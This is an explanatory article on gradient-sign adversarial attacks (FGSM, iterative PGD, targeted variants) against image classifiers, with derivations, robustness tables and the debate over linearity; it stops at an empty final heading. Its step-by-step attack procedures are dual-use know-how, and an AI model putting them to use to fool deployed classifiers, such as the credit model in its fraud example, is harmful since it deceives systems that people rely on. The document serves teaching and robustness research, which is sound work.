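# Gradient-Sign Adversarial Examples and the Study of Learned Features

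## Classifiers, input gradients and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes too small for a person to notice. Gradient-sign methods make such inputs with little computation, by moving every pixel value the same small distance up or down according to the sign of a derivative. Researchers use them to test how easily a model fails and to train models that fail less easily. They also compare an original image with its changed version, called its perturbed counterpart, to find out which properties the model relies on. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that such attacks have been studied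 most extensively on image classifiers.

### From pixels to a loss

A classifier takes an input and returns one score for each possible class. For example, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 48 small networks with one simple architecture on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An MNIST image is a grid of 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. As Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the network receives the image as a vector x of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

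The network turns those 784 numbers into 128, then 64, then 10. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b. In the two hidden layers, the ones between input and output, a function called ReLU then replaces every negative value with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂)

z = W₃h₂ + b₃

The ten entries of z are the raw class scores, called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1 and can serve as probabilities: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

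Suppose the image shows a 5, and the network gives the class "5" a logit of 4, the class "3" a logit of 2 and each of the other eight classes a logit of 0. Softmax then assigns a probability of 78% to the 5, 10.6% to the 3 and 1.4% to each of the rest.

Training requires a single number that measures how bad an answer is. For classifiers, this is usually the cross-entropy loss, which reduces to L = −log p_y when there is one correct label y. In the example, the loss is 0.25. If the scores for the 5 and the 3 were swapped, it would be 2.25.

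### One backward pass, two gradients

A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each of a set of numbers increases. The loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient for each. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights and biases, together called θ, against the gradient ∇_θL while the images stay fixed. To raise the loss, an attack keeps the trained θ fixed and moves the pixels along ∇ₓL. Inkawhich (2018) introduces the attack with this contrast in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library. For the 784-128-64-10 network, ∇_θL has 109,386 entries and ∇ₓL has 784, one for each pixel.

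Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train nearly all neural networks, computes both. It applies the chain rule one layer at a time, from the loss back to the input. For softmax followed by cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. In the example, this derivative is −0.22 for the 5, +0.106 for the 3 and +0.014 for each other digit, so the loss rises if the score of the 5 falls or any other score rises.

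The algorithm uses this vector twice. Combined with the activations h₂, it gives the derivatives for the weights W₃, which training wants. Multiplied by the transposed matrix W₃ᵀ, it gives the derivatives for h₂ itself, which the algorithm needs in order to repeat the procedure one layer further down. Hanada points out this double use at every layer. Below the first layer there are no more hidden units, only pixels, and there the same multiplication produces the input gradient:

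∇ₓL = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ (p − e_y)

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each hidden unit that ReLU left unchanged and a 0 for each one it set to zero. Ordinary training skips the final multiplication because it doesn't update the pixels.

The backward pass adds little computation, about as much as the forward pass. Without backpropagation, an attacker would have to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and recomputing the loss. This would take 784 extra forward passes for an MNIST digit and about 150,000 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

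All this assumes white-box access, in which the attacker has the whole model, including its weights. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but can still estimate the gradient from many queries. The attacker can also build the example on a substitute model and rely on transfer, which is when an example fools a model it wasn't made for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes the training data in white-box knowledge and classes intermediate cases, such as a known architecture with unknown weights, as gray-box.

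### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, the difference between the changed image and the original, with d components. Two norms, or measures of length, dominate the literature. The max norm is the largest single change:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

A perturbation budget ε caps the size of a perturbation, as measured by a chosen norm. Under a max-norm budget, all components of the image may change at once, each by up to ε. The allowed images fill a cube of side 2ε centered on the original, whereas a Euclidean budget allows a ball.

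Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales it to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets each stored value change by up to 8 in either direction, so 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. This is the usual max-norm budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) still uses it.

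Changes too small to matter individually can add up to a large Euclidean length in an image with many components, even though the max norm stays small. If one component moves by ε, both norms equal ε. If all d components move by ε, the max norm is still ε, but the Euclidean length is √(d·ε²) = ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 components, so changing every component by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, about 55 times the max norm. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the same change per component gives a length of 12.2.

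Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the precision of the data to argue for capping the largest change to any component rather than the total change. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier's output should not change when every component changes by less than that. This argument supports a budget of about 1/255, but not one of 8/255. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, remark that the conventional budgets are now well past the point where a perturbation is imperceptible.

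The meaning of ε also depends on the pixel scale, because many programs shift and rescale pixel values before the network receives them. Inkawhich's code converts each image back to the 0-to-1 scale before adding the perturbation, then clips the result to keep every pixel in that range. Clipping makes some pixels change by less than ε, so the length of the total change is at most ε√d.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

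Once a norm and a budget ε are fixed, one can check whether a perturbed input x′ satisfies ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and whether the classifier labels x correctly and x′ incorrectly. To be an adversarial example, x′ must also have the same true class as x, which no formula checks. The budget serves as a proxy for this condition, and how well it works depends on the data. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues defended a budget as large as 0.25 on the ground that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. A budget of 0.5 would make the task impossible, because every digit could then be changed into the same uniformly grey image.

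Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Inputs that it already got wrong without any attack count as failures. Inkawhich measured it for a small convolutional network on the 10,000 MNIST test images, using a gradient-sign attack:

| Budget ε (max norm) | Longest possible Euclidean change | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
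| 0 | 0 | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 96.3% |
| 0.10 | 2.8 | 90.6% |
| 0.15 | 4.2 | 77.9% |
| 0.20 | 5.6 | 55.8% |
| 0.25 | 7.0 | 32.5% |
| 0.30 | 8.4 | 16.5% |

The perturbations become visible at around ε = 0.15 and are obvious at 0.3, though Inkawhich notes that a person can still identify the digit in the examples shown. So calling a network "91% robust" is meaningless without giving the perturbation budget, such as ε = 0.1.

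Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the budget. Ismalej and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network in two ways with the same max-norm budget ε. Accuracy fell by 23.2 percentage points when they changed every pixel by the full ε, but by only 5.5 points when they scaled the gradient so that its largest component reached ε and the other pixels changed less. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy at that budget, because a better attack could find more failures.

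A network's accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, is not a substitute for its accuracy under attack. Pan saved a network's weights at short intervals during training. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 fell from 44% to 11%.

### Representations and features

Accuracy measures only whether the answer changed, so researchers look at the hidden layers to see how the network reached that answer. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it produces there. In the running example, h₁ is a representation with 128 numbers and h₂ is one with 64. h₂ comes from the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the class scores, and Ismalej and colleagues base all their geometric measurements on that layer.

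Each logit is a dot product with the penultimate layer h₂ plus a bias, z_k = w_k · h₂ + b_k, where w_k is the row of W₃ for class k. A perturbation can therefore change the prediction only if it changes at least one of these dot products. The ten rows span at most 10 of the 64 dimensions, which leaves at least 54 along which h₂ could shift, even by a large amount, without changing any logit or the prediction.

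A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as whether a digit contains a closed loop. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space rather than as a single hidden unit, and measure its strength by the dot product of the representation with that direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave an early reason for preferring directions. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, and then the images whose representations had the largest dot product with a randomly chosen direction. Both groups looked about equally coherent to a human viewer. This removed the grounds for giving individual units a special status, although looking coherent is a loose criterion and the test does not settle which directions a network actually uses.

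### The 2013 discovery and its cost

That paper is better known for its other finding, and for coining the term "adversarial example". Attacks on classifiers already existed. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with finding gradient-based attacks independently in 2013. The field was startled because deep image networks, then setting accuracy records, failed on changes that people could not see.

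Szegedy and colleagues did not fix a budget. They chose a wrong class t and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network answer t while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. Since that problem is hard to solve directly, they minimised a weighted sum in its place:

c·|r| + L(x + r, t)

The first term penalises the size of the change, and the second is the loss computed as though t were the correct answer. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may not change the prediction, while a small c produces t with more distortion than necessary. They therefore ran L-BFGS with a range of values for c. L-BFGS is an optimiser that takes many steps and uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves.

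The perturbations it found for AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, had an average root-mean-square change per component of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. For small MNIST networks, the average was between 0.058 and 0.14. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. A network still classified 51% of digits correctly after Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 had left them hardly readable, but it classified none of the adversarial digits correctly.

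An obvious remedy was to add such examples, correctly labelled, to the training data, but generating them with L-BFGS took a lot of computation. Each step needs at least one forward and one backward pass, and the search over c repeats the whole run. If one example takes 100 gradient computations (a round figure for illustration), one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes six million, compared with 60,000 in ordinary training. The examples may also stop working as training continues, because each update changes the weights they were made against.

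Szegedy and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on the original training set mixed with a pool of adversarial examples, continually replacing a random part of the pool. Test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the same size of network under weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The gain was modest, and the procedure did not scale. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues described it as "not practical at the time" because it required optimisation inside the training loop. Their replacement computed one gradient per example and used only the signs of its components.

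## How one step along the gradient's sign changes a prediction

Goodfellow and colleagues named their replacement the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It approximates the loss around an image with a linear function of the pixels, finds the change within the budget that raises that function most, and makes that change in one step.

### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL at the original image x, with one component g_i for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

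L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ = L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The attacker wants the δ that makes the sum largest while keeping every |δ_i| at or below ε. Under the max norm this is easy, because moving one component uses up none of the room for the others. The attacker can therefore maximise each term g_iδ_i separately. When g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and when g_i is negative, it is −ε. When g_i is zero, the choice doesn't affect the approximation, and δ_i stays at zero. Together,

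δ = ε · sign(g)

Every term now contributes ε|g_i|, so the predicted rise in the loss is

g·δ = ε Σ_i |g_i|

The sum Σ_i |g_i| is the 1-norm of g, written ‖g‖₁. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) state the problem for any kind of budget as finding the allowed perturbation whose inner product with the gradient is largest. The solution for a max-norm budget is the sign step, and other norms give different steps.

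Taking signs discards the size of the gradient, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 moves as far as one with a derivative of 10. This helps the attacker when the network is very confident. If the correct class has a probability of 99.99%, the vector p − e_y at the top of the network is almost zero, and the whole input gradient usually is too, but the sign step still has its full length. A pixel stays unchanged only where the computer rounds its derivative to exactly zero.

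### The procedure, line by line

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss L for the true label y.
2. Run the backward pass down to the pixels to obtain g.
3. Replace each component of g with its sign.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add the result to x.
5. Clip every pixel value to the valid range, 0 to 1.
6. Run the changed image through the network and check the predicted class.

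The last line is necessary because a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer. With ten classes, the correct one remains the top prediction as long as its probability is above 50%, which corresponds to a loss below 0.69. Once its probability falls below 10%, a loss above 2.30, some other class must be more likely. In between, the outcome depends on how the other nine classes share the remaining probability. The image of a 5 in the earlier example had a loss of 0.25, so an attack has to raise the loss by at least 0.44 to change the prediction.

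Clipping reduces the gain. A black pixel with a negative derivative cannot get darker, so its ε|g_i| drops out of the sum. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents code in which clipping is optional. The formula printed in the report omits the sign function and adds ε∇ₓJ to the image, where J is the loss. Implemented literally, this formula would produce a perturbation whose size depends on the gradient, so ε would no longer limit the perturbation's max norm.

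### Other ways to scale the gradient

Take an input with three components, a gradient g = (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of ε = 0.1. The sign step is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. An attacker could also keep the gradient's proportions and shrink it until its largest entry is 0.1, or until it has the same Euclidean length as the sign step:

| Perturbation | δ | Largest change | Euclidean length | Predicted gain |
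|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.35 |
| Gradient, largest entry set to 0.1 | (0.1, −0.05, 0.025) | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.2625 |
| Gradient, Euclidean length set to 0.173 | (0.151, −0.076, 0.038) | 0.151 | 0.173 | 0.397 |

Scaling the gradient so that its largest entry is 0.1 gains a quarter less than the sign step, because the second component moves only half as far as the budget allows and the third only a quarter as far. Scaling by Euclidean length gives the largest gain of the three, but it exceeds the max-norm budget in the first component. Under a Euclidean budget, it would be the best possible step. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the two alternatives as the "Fast Gradient L∞" and "Fast Gradient L₂" methods.

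In an image with thousands of components, a single large derivative can determine how the gradient is scaled, leaving nearly all the other components almost unchanged. That probably explains much of why the sign step did so much more damage than the scaled gradient in the test by Ismalej and colleagues.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose that all d components of the gradient have the same absolute size m. To first order, the sign step then raises the loss by ε·m·d. If a coin flip instead decides whether each input component goes up or down by ε, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε·m·√d. Both perturbations have the same max norm and the same Euclidean length, but the sign step changes the loss √d times as much as the random one typically does. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and about 388 for a 224 × 224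 colour photograph with 150,528 components.

In the earlier example, the network gave the 5 a logit of 4 and the 3 a logit of 2. Ignoring clipping, a step with ε = 0.1 closes that gap if each of the 784 pixels shifts it by an average of 0.026 per unit of pixel value and all the shifts are in the same direction. With random noise of the same size, each pixel would have to shift the gap by about 0.71 per unit for a typical draw to shift it by 2.

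The components of a real gradient differ in size. The advantage over noise is then ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which lies between 1 (when only one component is nonzero) and √d. If the components follow a normal distribution, the advantage is about 80% of √d, or 22 for MNIST and 310 for the photograph.

### The linear explanation and the attacks of 2014

In a linear model with weights w, the sign step changes the output w·x by ε‖w‖₁, which can grow in proportion to the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography", because the model responds to whatever aligns with its weights, even when the image contains other, much stronger signals. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they are designed to be nearly linear to make training easier. A ReLU unit, for example, is linear on either side of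 zero, and a maxout unit returns the largest of several linear functions. This explanation contradicted a 2013 guess by Szegedy and colleagues that the strong non-linearity of deep networks makes possible tiny pockets of adversarial examples, scattered densely through the space of images like the rational numbers among the reals.

For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step involves no approximation. With labels y = ±1, the loss log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) depends only on the margin y(w·x + b). Without clipping, the step lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, the most any perturbation in the box can, so the model misclassifies every image whose margin was smaller than that. The error rate of a model that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

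If deep networks are close enough to linear, the same cheap attack should break them too. Goodfellow and colleagues reported these results for networks with no defence:

| Model | Data | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
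| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixel values, which had a standard deviation of about 0.5, not to the 0-to-1 scale. Each value therefore moved by a fifth of a standard deviation. GoogLeNet's prediction changed from panda to gibbon with a much smaller step, ε = 0.007, which is about one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

A radial basis function (RBF) network recognises a class by how close an input lies to a stored centre. Its confidence falls in every direction away from that centre, whereas a linear unit's response grows without limit in one direction. The RBF network still got more than half of the attacked digits wrong, but with almost no confidence in those answers, compared with 60.6% average confidence on clean digits. This fits the linear explanation, though the networks differ in more than linearity. An RBF network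 also generalises poorly, and none of the deeper models built with enough quadratic behaviour to resist the attack could fit even its training data well.

They also tested two rival ideas. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which averaging should cancel out, but an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% under attack. The second was that a model would resist the attack if it were trained to represent the images themselves as well as their labels. One such generative model had an error rate of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under attack.

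Varying ε gave more direct evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in scattered pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved one image of a 4 along the sign direction by increasing amounts and plotted all ten logits. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the predictions stayed wrong over wide, continuous ranges of ε. An attacker therefore doesn't have to find a precise point, as long as the direction is roughly right and the step is large enough.

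The researchers also had to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. They proposed that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier and would therefore make the same mistakes. To test this, they made adversarial digits against a maxout network and ran them through a shallow softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The RBF network agreed with the maxout network in only 54.3% of such cases. Guessing uniformly among the nine wrong digits would produce 11% agreement, but that baseline is probably too low, because networks predict some classes more often than others on unfamiliar inputs. On random noise, for example, 45.3% of a maxout network's false detections were 5s and none were 8s.

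### Objections to linearity as a full explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. They pointed out that the change w·δ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original output w·x, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many pixels, and trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To fool them on 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the added dimensions had not made the classifier easier to fool.

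The strength of this objection depends on what the extra dimensions contain. Enlarging a digit repeats the same strokes in more pixels, so the evidence for the correct class grows as fast as the attack's effect. If the added inputs were instead independent noise centred on zero, their contribution to w·x would typically grow only as √d, more slowly than the attack's effect.

Their second example is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. A sign step still beats random noise by a factor of 71 (√5,000), but to flip the answer it has to change the whole right half by 0.5, to mid-grey, which really is between the two classes. High dimension therefore explains why the attack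 beats noise, but not why the boundary between classes lies so close to ordinary images.

Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbation that makes a linear model misclassify 3s and 7s is easy to see and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the one for GoogLeNet looks like fine random texture. They suggested that a classifier's boundary can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary, which brings it close to the data with little effect on accuracy.

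A direct test contradicted the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region of input space where the same hidden units are active. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every point where the straight line from an image to its FGSM counterpart crosses from one such region into another, and found that the line crossed many regions. For ordinarily trained networks on one dataset, the median line had 1.36 times as many linear pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction, although the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76. The pieces also had quite different slopes, and the gradient at the starting image was off by more than 250% on average across the images.

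This rules out the strict claim that an image and its counterpart lie on one flat piece of the loss, but the attack needs less than that. The true change in the loss adds up the slope along the whole route:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇ₓL(x + tδ)·δ dt

The integral is positive as long as the average gradient along the path has a positive dot product with δ. This can hold even if the gradients along the path differ from g in most of their components.

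Another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's findings is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks fail because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance, so they were more linear than the vulnerable ones. One possible way to square this with the success of the sign step is that the predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁, depends on the slope, so the step changes a linear function very little if its slope is small.

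Near-linearity is still the standard explanation for why FGSM works, and *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses it. It explains well why such a crude step succeeds, but explains much less about why networks learn slopes that are so easy to exploit. One rival explanation starts from superposition, the encoding of more features than a layer has dimensions.

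### Where the approximation breaks down

The linear prediction can be too low as well as too high. Suppose a step lowers the logit of the 5 from 4 to 2 and raises the logit of the 3 from 2 to 4. The derivatives of the loss with respect to these logits are −0.22 and +0.106 at the start, so the linear prediction is that the loss will rise by 0.65. It actually rises by 2.0, because the cross-entropy loss gets steeper as the correct class loses probability.

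Hidden units can have the opposite effect. As the image moves, some units switch on and others off, so the gradient changes. If the gradient starts at the earlier value g = (2, −1, 0.5), shrinks steadily along the sign direction, reaches zero at a distance of 0.05 per component and then reverses, the loss has risen by 3.5t − 35t² after a distance t. The rise peaks at 0.0875 after half the full step, at t = 0.05. It is back to zero after the full step, at t = 0.1, where the linear estimate was a rise of 0.35.

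In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found a similar effect when they attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A single step with ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale halved the network's accuracy, and raising ε to 32 made little further difference. Accuracy then declined slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, but at that size the perturbation also keeps people from recognizing the image.

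The best direction found by stronger attacks also differs from the gradient at x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that the correlation between successful perturbations and the initial gradient weakens as the budget grows. Some of these perturbations had a negative inner product with that gradient, so the linear approximation would have predicted a lower loss. At small budgets, the paper reports that the loss was often linear enough for the single step to land close to the result of a stronger attack.

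The shape of the loss depends on the model. *When cheap gradients fail* (2026), a study of simulated quantum classifiers, found that their loss flattens along the gradient within a single step of size ε, so the attack raises the loss by less than the linear prediction. Training can make the loss much more curved. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a network against single steps of 8/255 until its robustness collapsed. A step of 2/255 then fooled it far more often than one of 6/255.

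### Repeating the step

The obvious repair is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point and continue from there. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. It starts from x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the size of each step and Π projects the result back into the budget. For a max-norm budget and pixel values between 0 and 1, the projection is simple clipping. It replaces each component x′_i with

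min( 1, x_i + ε, max( 0, x_i − ε, x′_i ) )

Here x_i belongs to the original image, so the allowed box stays fixed however many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A targeted attack uses the loss for the target class and subtracts the step.

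This procedure is also called projected gradient descent (PGD), after the general method for optimising within a constraint. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point inside the box, so an attacker can restart the procedure many times from different points and keep the result that is worst for the model. Running k steps from each of r starting points takes k × r gradient computations.

In the three-component example with the reversing gradient, steps of 0.02 move the input to a distance of 0.04 from x and then to 0.06, where the signs flip and the next step moves it back. The attack then alternates between these two distances, and at both the loss has risen by 0.084, close to the maximum increase of 0.0875. In a real network the components need not reverse together. One pixel's value can reverse direction while its neighbour's continues to the edge of the box, so the attack can reach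 combinations that a single step from x does not. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) makes the related point that a fixed move of ε leaves much of the allowed region unexplored.

On an undefended network, extra steps may add little to the damage done by the first. Mądry and colleagues reduced an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% with one step at ε = 0.3. Extra steps matter for networks that resist a single step. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on multi-step examples and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under the single step, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty. Their robust MNIST network had 95.6% accuracy under the single step and 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts, so its error rate under the single step was 4.4%, less than half the 10.7% under the stronger attack.

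No finite number of steps is guaranteed to find the worst case, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack 100,000 times on each of five images. The peaks they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so a few restarts probably get close to the highest loss this kind of search can find. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated higher peaks could still exist.

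More steps also don't help if they are too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that PGD was weaker than single-step FGSM on both of its cybersecurity datasets. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so no input value could move by more than 0.10, even when the budget was 0.30. The paper attributes the result to repeated clipping, but this limit on distance alone explains it at large budgets. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD overtook FGSM. A later variant, APGD, adjusts the step size as it runs (*SDM*, 2026).

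*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps, which indicates how much repeating the step matters for a given image. When the similarity is near 1, the direction hardly changes, so one long step should do almost as well as several short ones. A similarity near 0 or below means that the gradient's direction changes substantially from step to step, so the direction computed at the start soon stops being accurate.

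### The single step in 2025 and 2026

FGSM now serves mainly as a baseline for measuring robustness. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) recommends it for teaching and for simple benchmarks such as MNIST, because it takes little compute and is easy to interpret. It treats PGD as the stronger reference. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stressed that FGSM's designers wanted speed and did not try to find the smallest perturbation that works.

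Current evaluations often run the single-step attack alongside others. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) lists it as one of eleven attacks, with a budget of 8/255. The PGD attack has a budget of 0.1, about three times as large, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of repeating the step. Other studies omit the single-step attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used untargeted PGD to attack the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about pictures. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it under attack.

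Researchers also use the step to measure how non-linear a network is in the direction of the attack. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) raises ε from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.001 and records how far the network's score falls at each value. The measure of non-linearity is how far that curve departs from a straight line, up to twice the smallest ε that causes an error.

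Speed matters most in training, where every image in every batch needs a new perturbation. In their 2018 lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues strongly discouraged using FGSM for defence as well as attack, because it relies on the gradient at one point to predict the loss across the whole box. Researchers have still kept working on it because it takes so little compute. Teymourian and colleagues still generate each training example from a single gradient. They start from a random point in the box and adjust the step length according to how quickly the gradient has been changing.

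## Untargeted and targeted versions of the step

The step described so far is an untargeted attack because it raises the loss for the correct class without specifying which wrong class the network should predict. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe a fraudster who wants a lender's credit model to rate them as a highly reliable client. An arbitrary error would not help this attacker. To make the gradient-sign step targeted, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen class instead of the correct one and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss falls.

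### One formula for each goal

Write J(x, y) for the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, on image x with label y. The two versions are

untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_true))

targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_target))

The untargeted version is the FGSM step derived earlier, which moves up the gradient of the loss. The targeted version aims to raise the probability of a target class by lowering the loss for that class, so it moves down the gradient. Kurakin and colleagues derive the minus sign by writing the attacker's goal as increasing log p_target, whose gradient is −∇ₓJ(x, y_target).

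Both versions require the same amount of computation and use the same perturbation budget and clipping. A targeted step can leave the prediction unchanged or produce a wrong class other than the target. Its success rate therefore depends on whether one counts every misclassification or only predictions of the target class.

### Choosing the label

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared several choices of label, along with a version that uses no label:

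| Label | Step | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| True class | x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_true)) | Make the correct answer less likely |
| Predicted class, the k with the largest p_k | x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_pred)) | Make the network's current answer less likely |
| Random class | x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_rand)) | Make an arbitrary class more likely |
| Least likely class, the k with the smallest p_k | x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y_LL)) | Make the most implausible class more likely |
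| None | x + ε · sign(∇ₓH(x)) | Make the network less certain |

The true and predicted labels give the same step when the network classifies the clean image correctly. When the network misclassifies it, the predicted-label step pushes the image away from a wrong answer and may correct the mistake. An attacker using the predicted label doesn't need to know the true one. Kurakin and colleagues recommended the predicted label for testing robustness because a perturbation built from the true label can reveal that label, an effect called label leaking.

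The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack makes the network classify a dog as an aeroplane, for example, rather than as a similar breed. Random targets include both similar and dissimilar classes. Researchers have also trained new networks on targeted examples labelled with their target class to find out what the perturbations contain.

The last row of the table uses the entropy of the prediction, H(x) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Raising it makes the network less certain without favouring any particular wrong answer. Near the maximum, whether the network makes an error depends on small differences between the class probabilities.

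Kurakin and colleagues also suggested maximising the cross-entropy between the network's predictions for the clean image and for the perturbed one. Its derivative with respect to the perturbed image's logits is p(x′) − p(x), which is zero when x′ = x. The gradient at the clean image therefore gives no direction for a single sign step, so the attacker first has to move the image slightly at random.

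### The gradient in a linear softmax model

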